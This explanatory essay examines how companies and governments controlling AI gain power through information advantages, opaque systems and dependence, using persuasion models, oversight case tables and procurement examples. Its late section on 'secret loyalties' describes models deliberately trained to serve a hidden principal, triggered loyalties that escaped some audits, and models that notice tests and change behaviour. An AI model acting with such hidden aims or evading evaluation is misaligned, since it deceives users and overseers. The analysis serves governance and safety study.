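# How AI systems can concentrate power through information advantage, opacity and dependence

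## Who controls an AI system, and what it means to hold power through one

People who control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can gain power over others by knowing things that others do not, running systems whose workings others cannot inspect, or supplying services that others cannot do without. Companies, company leaders and governments can all do this. How much power each can gain depends on who controls which parts of an AI system.

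### Power and concentration

Power is the ability to get other people to do, accept or believe what they otherwise would not. The three verbs reflect a long argument in American political science. Robert Dahl proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He then studied the city of New Haven and counted the people who got their proposals through on redevelopment, schools and party nominations as the most influential. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that this method missed anyone strong enough to keep a proposal from coming up. In 1974 Steven Lukes added those who shape what others want and believe. As Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl's definition was broad enough to cover these cases too, and the dispute was mostly about how to measure power.

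The measurement problem carries over to AI, because an option that an AI adviser never mentioned leaves almost no trace, unlike an order that someone obeys. A powerful party also does not always have to ask for what it wants. Baldwin notes that Dahl later rewrote the definition around the powerful party's preferences, partly to cover people who comply in advance. A regulator who drops a rule because a key supplier might dislike it has yielded to the supplier's power, even if the supplier never heard of the rule.

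Power over someone need not harm them. Lukes at first included harm in his definition of power but dropped it in 2005, giving seat belts, teaching and parenting as counter-examples. An AI company can likewise have a great deal of power over its customers and use it well, though the customers may be badly placed to judge whether it does.

Power concentrates when the ability to decide outcomes shifts from many people to few. Showing this requires comparing who held that ability before and after. A large company that has always been large is not an example, and neither is a tool that makes everyone more capable to the same degree.

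### How a language model gets made and sold

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its core is a very large set of numbers called weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, describes how developers produce them. Developers first gather and filter training data, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pre-training, software adjusts the weights as the model makes mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why few organisations try.

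Pre-training gives the model a broad base of information. In post-training, the developer then shapes how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding some answers and penalising others. This can influence what the model refuses to do and how it handles political questions. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as web search and content filters, and offers the result as an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send text to the model and get text back. Some developers instead release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers also use models internally without offering them to anyone.

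A deployed model usually also has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the user normally never sees. Several parties can each write part of it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a "chain of command" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override OpenAI's hard rules. Within those rules, the businesses have wide latitude and can steer even the model's point of view. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar scheme in which the model gives weight to instructions from Anthropic, from "operators" (the businesses) and from users.

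Hardly anyone can see all the instructions an AI system has been given. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, point out that a business adding its own instructions often cannot see what others have added, and that users see none of these additions. They also tested six commercial models on 50 demographic groups, putting a description of the audience either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt.

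A system prompt is also very easy to change, because it is just text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces edits to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, over one week in July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted a line telling the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a similar line. On 15 July it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Outsiders could follow these edits because xAI published the prompt, whereas most providers keep theirs confidential.

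### Who can see and change what

A controller is a person or organisation able to decide how an AI system is trained, instructed, offered or withdrawn. The "or" matters, because different parties often hold these abilities, and one system can have several controllers. For a model that a developer sells as a service and does not publish, the usual division looks roughly like this:

| | Weights and training data | System prompt | Usage logs | Unreleased models |
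|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Holds and changes both | Writes the first layer | Sees those on its own service; elsewhere it depends on the contract | Builds, tests and uses them |
| Cloud host | Runs a copy of the model; does not direct its training | Carries it, but does not normally write it | May store and review them | Has only what the developer delivers |
| Organisation that deploys the model | Has neither | Writes its own layer; often cannot see the developer's | Can keep those of its own users | Has none, unless the developer grants early access |
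| Government | Has neither by default | Writes a layer as a customer; can require disclosure by law | Can keep its own; can seek others by legal means | Depends on what developers offer or the law compels |
| User | Has neither | Sees little or nothing; may add low-ranking preferences | Sees own conversations | Has none |

Anyone with enough hardware can hold the weights of an open-weight model and write its system prompt, though publishing the weights does not by itself reveal the training data.

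The company that hosts a model can also control who sees its prompts and replies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS alone operates, so the developer cannot see customers' prompts or the model's replies. The terms on access to this data changed twice in 2026. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required all prompts and outputs for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days on every platform. At launch, customers who wanted those models through Bedrock had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, which Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* criticised as the end of the service's neutrality. By September, Anthropic was withdrawing the rule for business customers, who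 had complained that they could not use the models with sensitive material, as Willing reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores the text and may review it, Anthropic does not receive it, and some customers can qualify for no storage.

So a change in the terms of service can give a developer the ability to see what its customers are doing, or take it away. In this case large customers had enough influence to push back, which a single user would not have had.

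Governments vary more than any other party in the table. A government that runs a model on its own secure computers can shut the developer out. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April that the Pentagon can test its models before deploying them, but that Anthropic has no visibility into them and no "kill switch" afterwards, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If that is right, the Pentagon controlled the models' daily use, while Anthropic still decided how they were trained and whether to offer the next one. Governments can also make laws, and some already require vendors to disclose system prompts, as Neumann and colleagues note.

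Outsiders know least about the last column. Companies already use some models they have not released, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Published rules may not cover these models. For example, the document in which Anthropic describes Claude's intended behaviour is about models that it deploys externally.

Even the developer's control is incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its published rules, partly because training can produce behaviour that nobody intended.

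### How the three mechanisms combine

A party has an information advantage when it knows something relevant to a decision that the other side does not know and cannot easily find out. It can then act on that knowledge first or choose what to pass on. Opacity prevents people from objecting to being steered, because they cannot find out how a system reaches its outputs or whose aims it serves. The system's workings may be hidden by choice (shallow opacity) or beyond everyone's understanding, including the developer's (deep opacity). Dependence lets a supplier demand more from people who need its service and have no good alternative, a relation that the sociologist Richard Emerson analysed in 1962.

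Suppose a health ministry rents a model to summarise evidence and rank bids for hospital software. The supplier runs the model on its own machines and keeps the logs. After four years, most of the analysts who used to do this work have left. The supplier's managers can tell from the logs which reforms the minister is considering before parliament can. One manager adds an instruction to the system prompt to slightly favour bids from a sister company. An official notices that the rankings look odd but cannot see the instruction, and the ministry has nobody left to redo the ranking by hand.

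Removing any one element would weaken the managers' position. If the official could read the prompt, they would find the line in minutes. If the analysts were still there, they could check the ranking. Without the logs, the managers would have to guess at the minister's plans. The combination of opacity and dependence seems especially awkward for the ministry. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the related claim that decision-making power gathers with the provider when users neither understand a system's purpose nor have a real choice about it. The paper argues that explaining which variables drive the system's outputs does not solve this problem, because it leaves open who decides whether to adopt the system and which decisions to withhold from it.

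### Market, political and extreme concentration

Writers on AI and power often slide between three levels of concentration, and evidence for one can get mistaken for evidence for another.

Market concentration means that a few firms make most of the sales, or own most of the chips and data centres, which gives them power over prices and terms. Political concentration means that fewer people decide public matters, such as what the law says, whom the police watch or what the ministry in the example buys. Market concentration can contribute to political concentration. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, argues that AI concentration is more than a competition issue, and is at its worst where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate, change provider or get a review. A rival product does not help a worker whose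 employer chose the software. But either kind of concentration can occur without the other. A dominant firm may face strong courts and a hostile legislature, and a government can concentrate political power with AI bought in a perfectly competitive market.

Extreme power concentration is a state in which a very small group makes the decisions that matter and nobody can remove or check it. This definition combines two accounts. Hadshar emphasizes scope, with a small number of people making all the important decisions. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, require three things: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Ordinary dictatorships and monopolies do severe harm but don't meet the third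 condition.

The levels are far apart. Hadshar estimates that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output and no country earns more than a quarter. Even a group that used AI to seize a powerful government would be far from controlling every important decision, because no single institution makes them all now. Market shares alone, however unequal, don't show that concentration will lead to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that anyone who claims this has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

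### People using AI, and AI acting for itself

In all these cases, people hold power through AI. A different worry is that AI systems might seize power for themselves, or that human influence might decline as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without anyone seizing power. The second possibility is called gradual disempowerment. Hadshar admits that the distinction is not sharp, since many scenarios involve some of both.

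Some writers would reject the line altogether. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. It argues that such systems already screen job applicants and decide loans with little human involvement, and that nobody can fully trace the effects to any one person. It does not claim that the systems are conscious or are persons. The proposal has some merit, since developers cannot entirely predict their own models. But when the question is who gains power, treating the systems as actors risks hiding the people who control them. When the Grok prompt changed three times in a week, for example, somebody at xAI made each change.

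### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence on these mechanisms varies widely in strength. Theory can explain why an information advantage or a lack of alternatives should give power, but not how much. Controlled experiments are the best way to show cause and effect, such as whether a hidden instruction to a chatbot changes what its users think, but they tend to be short and to take place outside government. Counts of what developers disclose, or of how many suppliers a buyer can choose from, show who is in a position to use power but are little evidence of whether anyone does. Documented cases show people using power, but they are a skewed sample because successfully concealed uses go undocumented. There are no observed cases of extreme power concentration, only scenarios and expert estimates, which deserve the least weight.

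## Theory: how knowing more than others becomes power

Economists worked out how information advantages operate long before language models existed. One of their first results was that such an advantage can hurt the person who has it.

### Hidden quality and discounted advice

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considered a used-car market in which only the owners know how good their cars are. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 dollars, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of 1,000 dollars, only owners who value their cars at 1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 500 to their owners and 750 to buyers, so nobody pays 1,000. The same happens at every other price, so no cars sell. The owner of an excellent car gains nothing from knowing that it is excellent, because buyers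 have no reason to believe the owner.

When buyers or lenders cannot judge quality, those who can solve that problem gain power. Guarantees, brand names and professional licences reassure buyers, but Akerlof remarked that such institutions can also concentrate power. In India at the time he wrote, investors who feared fraud put their money into ventures run by "managing agencies" known for honesty, and these agencies controlled about two-thirds of the assets of public limited companies. Village moneylenders charged 15 to 50% interest, while the best rates at big city banks were 6 to 10%. An outsider who undercut the moneylender would attract the borrowers least likely to repay, because only the moneylender knew who they were. An AI supplier with years of a customer's logs could be in a similar position if its rivals cannot get those logs.

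Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an informed adviser whose interests differ from the listener's will report only a rough range. Suppose a hospital needs between 0 and 100 million euros, with every amount equally likely. The ministry wants to fund exactly what the hospital needs, while the adviser, who knows the figure, wants 10 million more than that. If the ministry believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 million to each. The ministry would learn to subtract it, the adviser would add more, and the ministry could no longer rely on exact figures. The most informative arrangement that neither side has reason to abandon is for the adviser to say only "low" (under 30 million) or "high", and for the ministry to pay 15 or 65 million accordingly.

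The average grant is then 50 million, the same as the average need. Although the adviser knows far more than the ministry, the adviser gains no extra money on average, and the vague advice leaves both worse off. Advice gets more precise as the two sides' aims get closer. In this example, the ministry would believe nothing said by an adviser who wanted at least 25 million extra.

### How an adviser can steer someone who knows it is biased

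An adviser does much better if it can commit in advance to a reporting rule that the listener knows. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers apply to a ministry.

The ministry approves a project only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. It knows that 30 projects in every 100 are good, so without advice it rejects them all. The adviser can tell good projects from bad ones and wants as many approvals as possible. It recommends all 30 good projects and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A recommended project therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being good, and the ministry approves it. (If the ministry hesitates at exactly 50%, the adviser can recommend one fewer bad project.) The ministry approves 60 projects in every 100, although it knows that 70 are bad and that the adviser designed the rule to win approvals.

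No rule can do better against a ministry that reasons correctly. Its beliefs can rise or fall with each report, but they must average the 30% it started with. If it approves a share *f* of projects, each at least 50% likely to be good, then 0.5 × *f* cannot exceed 0.3, so *f* cannot exceed 60%.

| Ministry's situation | Projects approved, out of 100 | Right decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 0 | 70 |
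| Honest adviser | 30 | 100 |
| Biased adviser, known rule | 60 | 70 |
| Biased adviser that the ministry takes to be honest | 100 | 30 |
| Biased adviser and a second, independent one | 43 | 80 |

The adviser's knowledge could have helped the ministry make 30 more right decisions, but the ministry makes only as many as it would with no adviser. It keeps listening because it is no worse off. The adviser still has power by Dahl's definition, because the ministry approves 60 projects that it would otherwise have rejected. People in a laboratory behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that single advisers chose noisy reports and that the people they advised followed them.

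Asking the adviser more questions may not help. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied an AI adviser that wants a user to answer "yes" to as many yes-or-no questions as possible. If the questions are unrelated, the user again gets no more right than by guessing from general knowledge. If the answers are linked, the user may do better, because a message about one can reveal something about another. But this closes at most half the gap to a perfect score, so someone who would get seven out of ten right alone can expect at most 8.5.

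The fourth row of the table is the worst for the ministry. If it believes that the adviser recommends only good projects, the adviser can recommend all 100, and the ministry then makes 40 fewer right decisions than it would with no advice. A trusting listener can therefore be harmed, whereas a wary one loses only the benefit of the adviser's knowledge. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, those people are probably not reasoning as the model assumes. Experiments are needed to find out where users of AI assistants fall between these two cases.

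Whether an AI company can commit to a rule is less clear. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats releasing a model with fixed weights as a commitment, which seems reasonable for the weights. But a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, as xAI did with Grok's, and users normally cannot see the prompt. Without a known rule, they cannot work out how far to trust a recommendation. This should weaken the company when users are careful, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser never gains more without commitment than with it. But trusting users lose the main thing that might have made them suspicious, a rule they could see.

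Suppose the ministry also has a second adviser, who has no stake in the outcome, judges projects independently and is right 80% of the time. The first adviser's recommendations leave the ministry equally inclined to approve or reject, so the second adviser's opinion decides whether a recommended project is approved. If the first adviser kept to its old rule, the ministry would approve 30 of the 60 recommended projects and get 88 decisions right.

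A first adviser that expected this would change its rule. Its best option is to sort the projects into two groups. Those in the small group are 80% likely to be good, and the ministry approves them whatever the second adviser thinks. Those in the large group are 20% likely to be good, and the ministry approves them only if the second adviser supports them. This wins about 43 approvals. The ministry gets 80 decisions right, the same number as with the second adviser alone. The first adviser still keeps the whole benefit of its knowledge, but a less knowledgeable rival has cut its approvals by more than a quarter.

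### Moving local knowledge to the centre

In these models, one party happens to know more. AI can also change who knows what inside an organisation, and therefore who makes decisions.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek said that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local, changes quickly and is hard to put into words. A shopkeeper knows what the regulars like, and a haulier knows which lorries are half empty. No planner could collect all this in time, so the people on the spot had to decide. Even a planner who had collected it could not have thought it all through.

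Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn this into a model of ownership. People put more work into something if they could still profit from it after a partnership broke down. Suppose a cafe manager has learned the neighbourhood's tastes, and this knowledge exists only in the manager's head. Owning the cafe would strengthen the manager's incentives but not those of headquarters, which cannot use the cafe properly without the manager. The manager should therefore own it.

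If AI can extract the manager's knowledge from sales records, cameras and transcripts, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the cafe. It can then coordinate all its cafes, which may be worth more than the managers' extra effort. In the model, central ownership is sure to produce more value if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

where N is the number of cafes, K is the number whose information headquarters can process, λ is how many times coordination multiplies the return on effort, and α is the share of that return a manager could get without headquarters. Take 100 cafes and an α of one-fifth. If headquarters can process information from only ten cafes, coordination has to multiply returns about twelvefold to guarantee that centralising pays. If it can process all 100, a factor of 1.2 is enough. So AI favours the centre twice over, by making knowledge easier to move and by raising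 K.

Most of the early evidence for this predates modern AI. In the 1980s the American biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store stocked. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today, and studies find that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger. These trends fit the theory, but a lot else changed in retail over those decades, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not claim that the trends will necessarily continue with more powerful AI.

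Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give several reasons why decisions might stay dispersed. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as a reading of someone's face or experience of very rare cases. Signals take time to travel, so a machine on the spot can sometimes react faster than a distant one. Even AI agents may need the authority to deal with events that no contract covers. Competition law, privacy rules and licensing can block centralisation where it would be efficient, and people may simply want a human judge or pilot. AI can also give a local manager knowledge that only headquarters used to have. They expect the technical obstacles to shrink as AI improves, which seems right, but whether the legal obstacles last depends on whether people keep those laws in place.

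The model is mainly about which arrangement produces the most value, and less about who ends up with power. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect managers to lose bargaining power and to have less reason to develop their skills. They add that large firms can lobby more effectively and that firms whose AI systems filter the news gain influence over public debate. It is also unclear who the "centre" is. If a cafe chain rents its AI, the supplier may end up holding the codified knowledge, depending on who keeps the logs.

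The people whose knowledge gets codified may receive very little for it. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and the returns go to whoever has the scale and capital to gather and process it. They want journalists, researchers and ordinary users to form groups that negotiate over the use of their data. Their argument is weakened by the fact that cheap copying hurts AI companies too. They mention, for example, that developers try to train models on their rivals' outputs. Their conclusion therefore depends on AI companies being better than everyone else at keeping secrets or at using what they know. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

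### Knowing the person

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff argued that companies which record what people do online learn to predict their behaviour, while those people learn almost nothing about the companies. For her, the important question is who gets to learn from the data, and who decides that.

Zuboff's critics have reasonably asked how far those who can predict people's behavior can also change it. The persuasion model shows one way prediction could help. Suppose the adviser serves two ministries, a lenient one that approves projects at 50% and a strict one that insists on 75%. If the adviser can't tell them apart and has to use the same rule for both, its best plan is to meet the strict ministry's standard. It recommends 30 good projects and 10 bad ones, and both ministries approve all 40. The lenient ministry then makes 90 right decisions. Once the adviser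 learns which ministry is which, it goes back to recommending 60 projects to the lenient one, whose right decisions fall from 90 to 70.

AI assistants that remember past conversations can learn many such facts. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) argues that this differs from an ordinary information advantage because the user once knew everything in those conversations too. But the user forgets, while the system and the company behind it can keep the whole history, search it and choose which parts to bring up.

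They describe four ways better memory can become power. A system can remind a user of past episodes that favour a particular choice. It can settle arguments about what happened, as when a company produces old chat logs to defend refusing a loan and the customer has no record of their own. Users may come to rely on it to remember their plans and promises, and lose that help if they leave. Over years, it can also build a picture of what a person fears or cannot resist.

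Dorri and Zwick offer no data, only propositions for others to test. They expect the effects to be strongest in long, high-stakes relationships, such as those involving health or money, and weaker where users can see and delete what the system has stored. They also think a moderate amount of memory makes people better off. Giving users a copy of their logs would largely solve the problem of one-sided evidence. It would do much less about the company's picture of their weaknesses, because the company can compare one person's history with millions of others and the user cannot.

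### When knowing more gives little power

Distrust is the simplest defence, but it means giving up useful advice. A ministry can do better by committing to a higher standard. If it refuses any project less than 90% likely to be good, the adviser can get only about three bad projects approved along with the 30 good ones, and the ministry makes about 97 decisions correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a listener who could credibly threaten to reject anything short of certainty would force the adviser to reveal everything. That threat is hard to carry out when a project is 80% likely to be good, though fixed procurement rules might help.

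It also matters who makes the final decision. Deimen and Szalay (2017) compared asking an expert for advice with letting the expert decide, when the expert also chooses what to find out. An expert who makes the decision gathers information that serves its own ends. They identify cases in which an expert who has to persuade the decision-maker gathers information that is equally useful to both. In those cases, keeping the decision works better than delegating it.

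Another defence is to demand proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* cites 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom as the origin of a line of models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. In the simplest of these, a wary listener learns everything. If the adviser can prove that a good project is good, the ministry can treat every unproven project as bad, so the adviser has to prove each of the 30 good ones to get it approved.

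This works only if the ministry knows what the adviser could have proved. Outsiders who don't know what a company has learned from an unreleased model can infer little from the company's silence. Proof also helps less if the adviser decides what to test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an adviser who picks the test, and can hide the result but not fake it, still wins 60 approvals. A company could publish only accurate test results and still mislead people a good deal by choosing which tests to run.

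In theory, competition is the most promising defence. In the model of *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), rivals who each want a customer to choose their proposal reveal more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure when there are very many of them. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) finds that a listener who can choose among several advisers gets the whole benefit of their information if the advisers are even slightly unsure of each other's aims. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing advisers together revealed more than a single adviser did.

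Collina and colleagues (2025) show that a user can do about as well with biased AI models from several companies as with one perfectly loyal model, provided that some weighted mix of the companies' aims comes close to the user's own. For example, if every drug company offered doctors an AI model that favoured its own drugs, the biases would cancel out. On survey questions, a mix of language models' answers matched people's opinions better than any single model's did. But a mix cannot cancel a bias that all the companies share. For instance, AI companies might all prefer lighter regulation of AI or want users to spend more time with their products.

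When companies compete, being known can protect users instead of endangering them. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that tailor a model to each user with companies that have to offer everyone the same one. Under a similar condition on the companies' aims, tailoring protects every user, because rivals compete for each person separately. With a single model for everyone, a company may hold back information that it doesn't want some users to have, and all users can end up learning nothing useful. So the lenient ministry was right to hide its standard from a single adviser, but might do better to reveal it to several competing ones.

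Several of these results, including the one on tailored models, assume that users can tell which adviser serves them best and are free to choose it. That is realistic for film recommendations, where a bad choice wastes an evening. A ministry that takes advice on hospital software may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and by then it may have no practical way to change adviser.

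## Theory: how systems that cannot be inspected protect their controllers

A ministry that cannot judge advice by its results could try to judge the system that produced it. It could ask what instructions the model had, what the supplier trained it to do, and why it ranked one bid above another. Opacity makes all these questions harder to answer, but it has different causes, and the cause affects who benefits.

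### Where opacity comes from

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), a study of credit scoring, search engines and finance, the law professor Frank Pasquale put most of the blame on secrecy. A black box can be a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, or a device whose workings outsiders cannot see, and he argued that firms in these industries were becoming both. They recorded their customers in detail, while secrecy laws kept the public from learning much about the firms. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reads Pasquale as describing systems that outsiders could have understood if the operators had let them.

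Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, adds two sources of opacity. Most people cannot read computer code, so they would learn little if it were published. Machine-learning systems, which derive their own rules from huge numbers of examples, can also be too complex even for experts to follow. Danaher (2016), in *What's happening inside the black box?*, considers remedies. Legislators could remove the legal protection for secrets, or appoint auditors to examine the secrets for the public, as regulators examine drugs. Schools could teach programming, and specialist journalists could explain the technicalities. But neither law nor education makes a machine-learning system simple enough to understand, and the only cure Danaher sees is to stop relying on such systems.

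Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, asks to whom a system is opaque. Opacity is shallow when a bank tells an applicant that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out why. Müller treats this as a matter of power. Under what he calls standard opacity, the bank's own analysts do not know why either. In its narrow sense, his term "deep opacity" covers questions that no analyst could ever answer, such as what a set of personal data might reveal once combined with other data. In its wider sense, it also includes standard opacity.

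### How far disclosure helps

Rost compares six oversight arrangements, five for AI and one for nuclear material, and rates each on six requirements from political theory. These include whether affected people can contest decisions and whether outsiders can correct the system.

| Arrangement | What keeps overseers from understanding | Would disclosure be enough? | Requirements strained or failing, out of 6 |
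|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Trade secrets | Yes | 3 |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Over 1,250 authorised devices and too few staff | Partly | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness into technical rules | Partly | 3 |
| Nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Inspectors can count centrifuges, but not an AI system's abilities | No | 2 |
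| UK AI Security Institute | Models can notice tests and change their behaviour | No | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary safety commitments | Companies write, run and interpret their own checks | No | 6 |

Apart from the nuclear case, the table runs from systems that overseers could easily understand to systems that may outperform their overseers. Rost concludes that secrecy is the main obstacle to oversight at the top of the table, where disclosure removes it, but that disclosure stops working towards the bottom.

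Rost offers this only as a hypothesis, and the hypothesis is fairly fragile. The same person designed the framework and gave all the ratings. The most capable models also have the weakest institutions overseeing them, so six cases cannot show whether capability or weak oversight causes the trouble. Excluding the voluntary commitments mostly removes the pattern. The medical regulator shows the least strain, probably because it can order recalls, even though the devices it oversees are more complex than sentencing software. As Rost notes, a regulator can shut a system down without understanding it. The last row also seems to reflect a lack of outside authority more than a lack of knowledge. If AI companies published everything, outsiders would understand more but still could not force them to change anything.

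### Telling an error from a choice

Suppose a supplier's model ranks bids for hospital software, and a rejected bidder suspects it of favouring the supplier's sister company. When the sister company's bid and a rival's are equally good, a fair model should pick the sister company's half the time. If a hidden instruction raises this to 60%, an investigator would need roughly 150 such comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias and at most a 5% chance of accusing a fair model, but the bidder has seen only one.

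Someone with all the rankings could detect the tilt but could not tell whether anyone had put it there. The model might have picked it up from old procurement records that happened to praise the sister company. To tell an error from a deliberate choice, the investigator would need the prompt, the training records or a witness. Without these, the bidder cannot prove whose interests the ranking served and has very little to base an appeal on. Müller similarly argues that people who ask why a bank turned them down want a justification they could dispute, not just an account of what caused the output. He adds that opacity also undermines consent, because people cannot give informed consent to the use of their data without knowing at least the main consequences.

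American defendants have been in much the same position as the bidder. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check the program's secret method, but it still let judges use the scores if they came with written warnings and were not the deciding factor. ProPublica journalists analyzed data on many defendants and found that the program wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. No defendant could have discovered this from their own score, and the data did not show whether anyone intended it. According to Rost, anyone with statistical training could have assessed the program if they had been able to see it.

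*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes that organisations should sometimes have to justify keeping their systems secret. Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that rivals would copy their system or that applicants would game it. Either claim may be true, but it can also hide choices that serve the organisation at the public's expense. The system's errors can help reveal such choices. For example, a landlord loses a lot from a bad tenant but little from turning away a good one, so a landlord's screening tool may reject far too many good tenants. Under the proposal, if errors are mostly in one direction, or affect some groups much more than others, courts would presume that the organisation must disclose more unless it can show good reason not to.

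They also argue that a model's owner can usually reveal what kind of data went into it and how they designed it, even when nobody can explain its outputs. I think this is the most useful point in the debate about disclosure. The ministry can discover that someone told the model to favour one bidder without knowing how billions of weights produce a ranking. If it asks about the instructions and the supplier replies that nobody really understands these models, the supplier is using the model's real complexity as an excuse to keep the instructions secret.

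### Secret loyalty

An aim trained into a model's weights is much harder to find than one written in its system prompt. Anyone who obtains the prompt can read it, but researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a particular party, called the principal, without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, compares such a model to a human spy, who appears to serve one institution while working for someone else. This is the extreme case of opacity protecting a controller, because one party knows the model's purpose and others cannot reliably discover it by inspecting the model.

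A model with a narrow secret loyalty might take one fixed action when a certain phrase appears, while a model with a broad one would look for ways to help its principal in every conversation. Forethought uses the term "secret loyalty" only for models that pursue the principal's interests flexibly, but the research agenda also includes the narrow kind. Researchers have built models with narrow loyalties that some audits missed, but the agenda leaves open whether anyone can build a model with a broad one using current methods.

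Ordinary bias does not need a beneficiary. Amazon developed a CV-screening tool that put women at a disadvantage, as Cofone and Strandburg recall, but it was not serving anyone in particular. Under open loyalty, a model follows its maker's published rules and may well favour the maker. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) argues that market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with this favouritism because people know about it.

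A model may also acquire aims that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other...*, distinguishes whether someone planted an aim from whether the aim is loyalty to someone, two questions that people often confuse. For instance, an extremist could plant an ideology in a model, and careless training could accidentally produce loyalty to a chief executive.

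Someone has to plant a secret loyalty in a model, and that person may leave traces in the company's logs or be deterred by the threat of punishment. Loyalty to a person also narrows the search, because investigators can list the people the model is likely to serve and test for each one, whereas a misaligned model could have almost any aim. But a secretly loyal model has a human ally who may have money, staff and legal authority. A misaligned model would have to find allies by deceiving people or bargaining with them.

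It can be very hard for outsiders to tell whether someone deliberately planted a loyalty in an AI system. In July 2025, Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, though a deliberate one might have looked much the same. The LessWrong essay points out that if accidental loyalties are common, planted ones are easier to pass off as accidents. An executive whose company's model favours them could blame the training, whether or not that was the cause.

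### Who gains when nobody understands the system

A developer that cannot understand its own model may still gain an information advantage from the model's opacity, because a controller can know what a system is for without knowing how it works. But the developer's own lack of understanding does rule out some of the looser claims about black boxes.

A developer that has rewarded a model for praising the developer's products knows what it rewarded. It can also compare the model before and after training and test it as often as it likes. Outsiders often have only black-box access, so they can question the model but cannot see its weights or training data. The developer therefore knows things about the model's purpose that outsiders do not, even though it may understand how the model works little better than they do. The developer also has an advantage in technical skill, but a large customer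 can hire experts, and AI models that explain code should make this gap easier to close.

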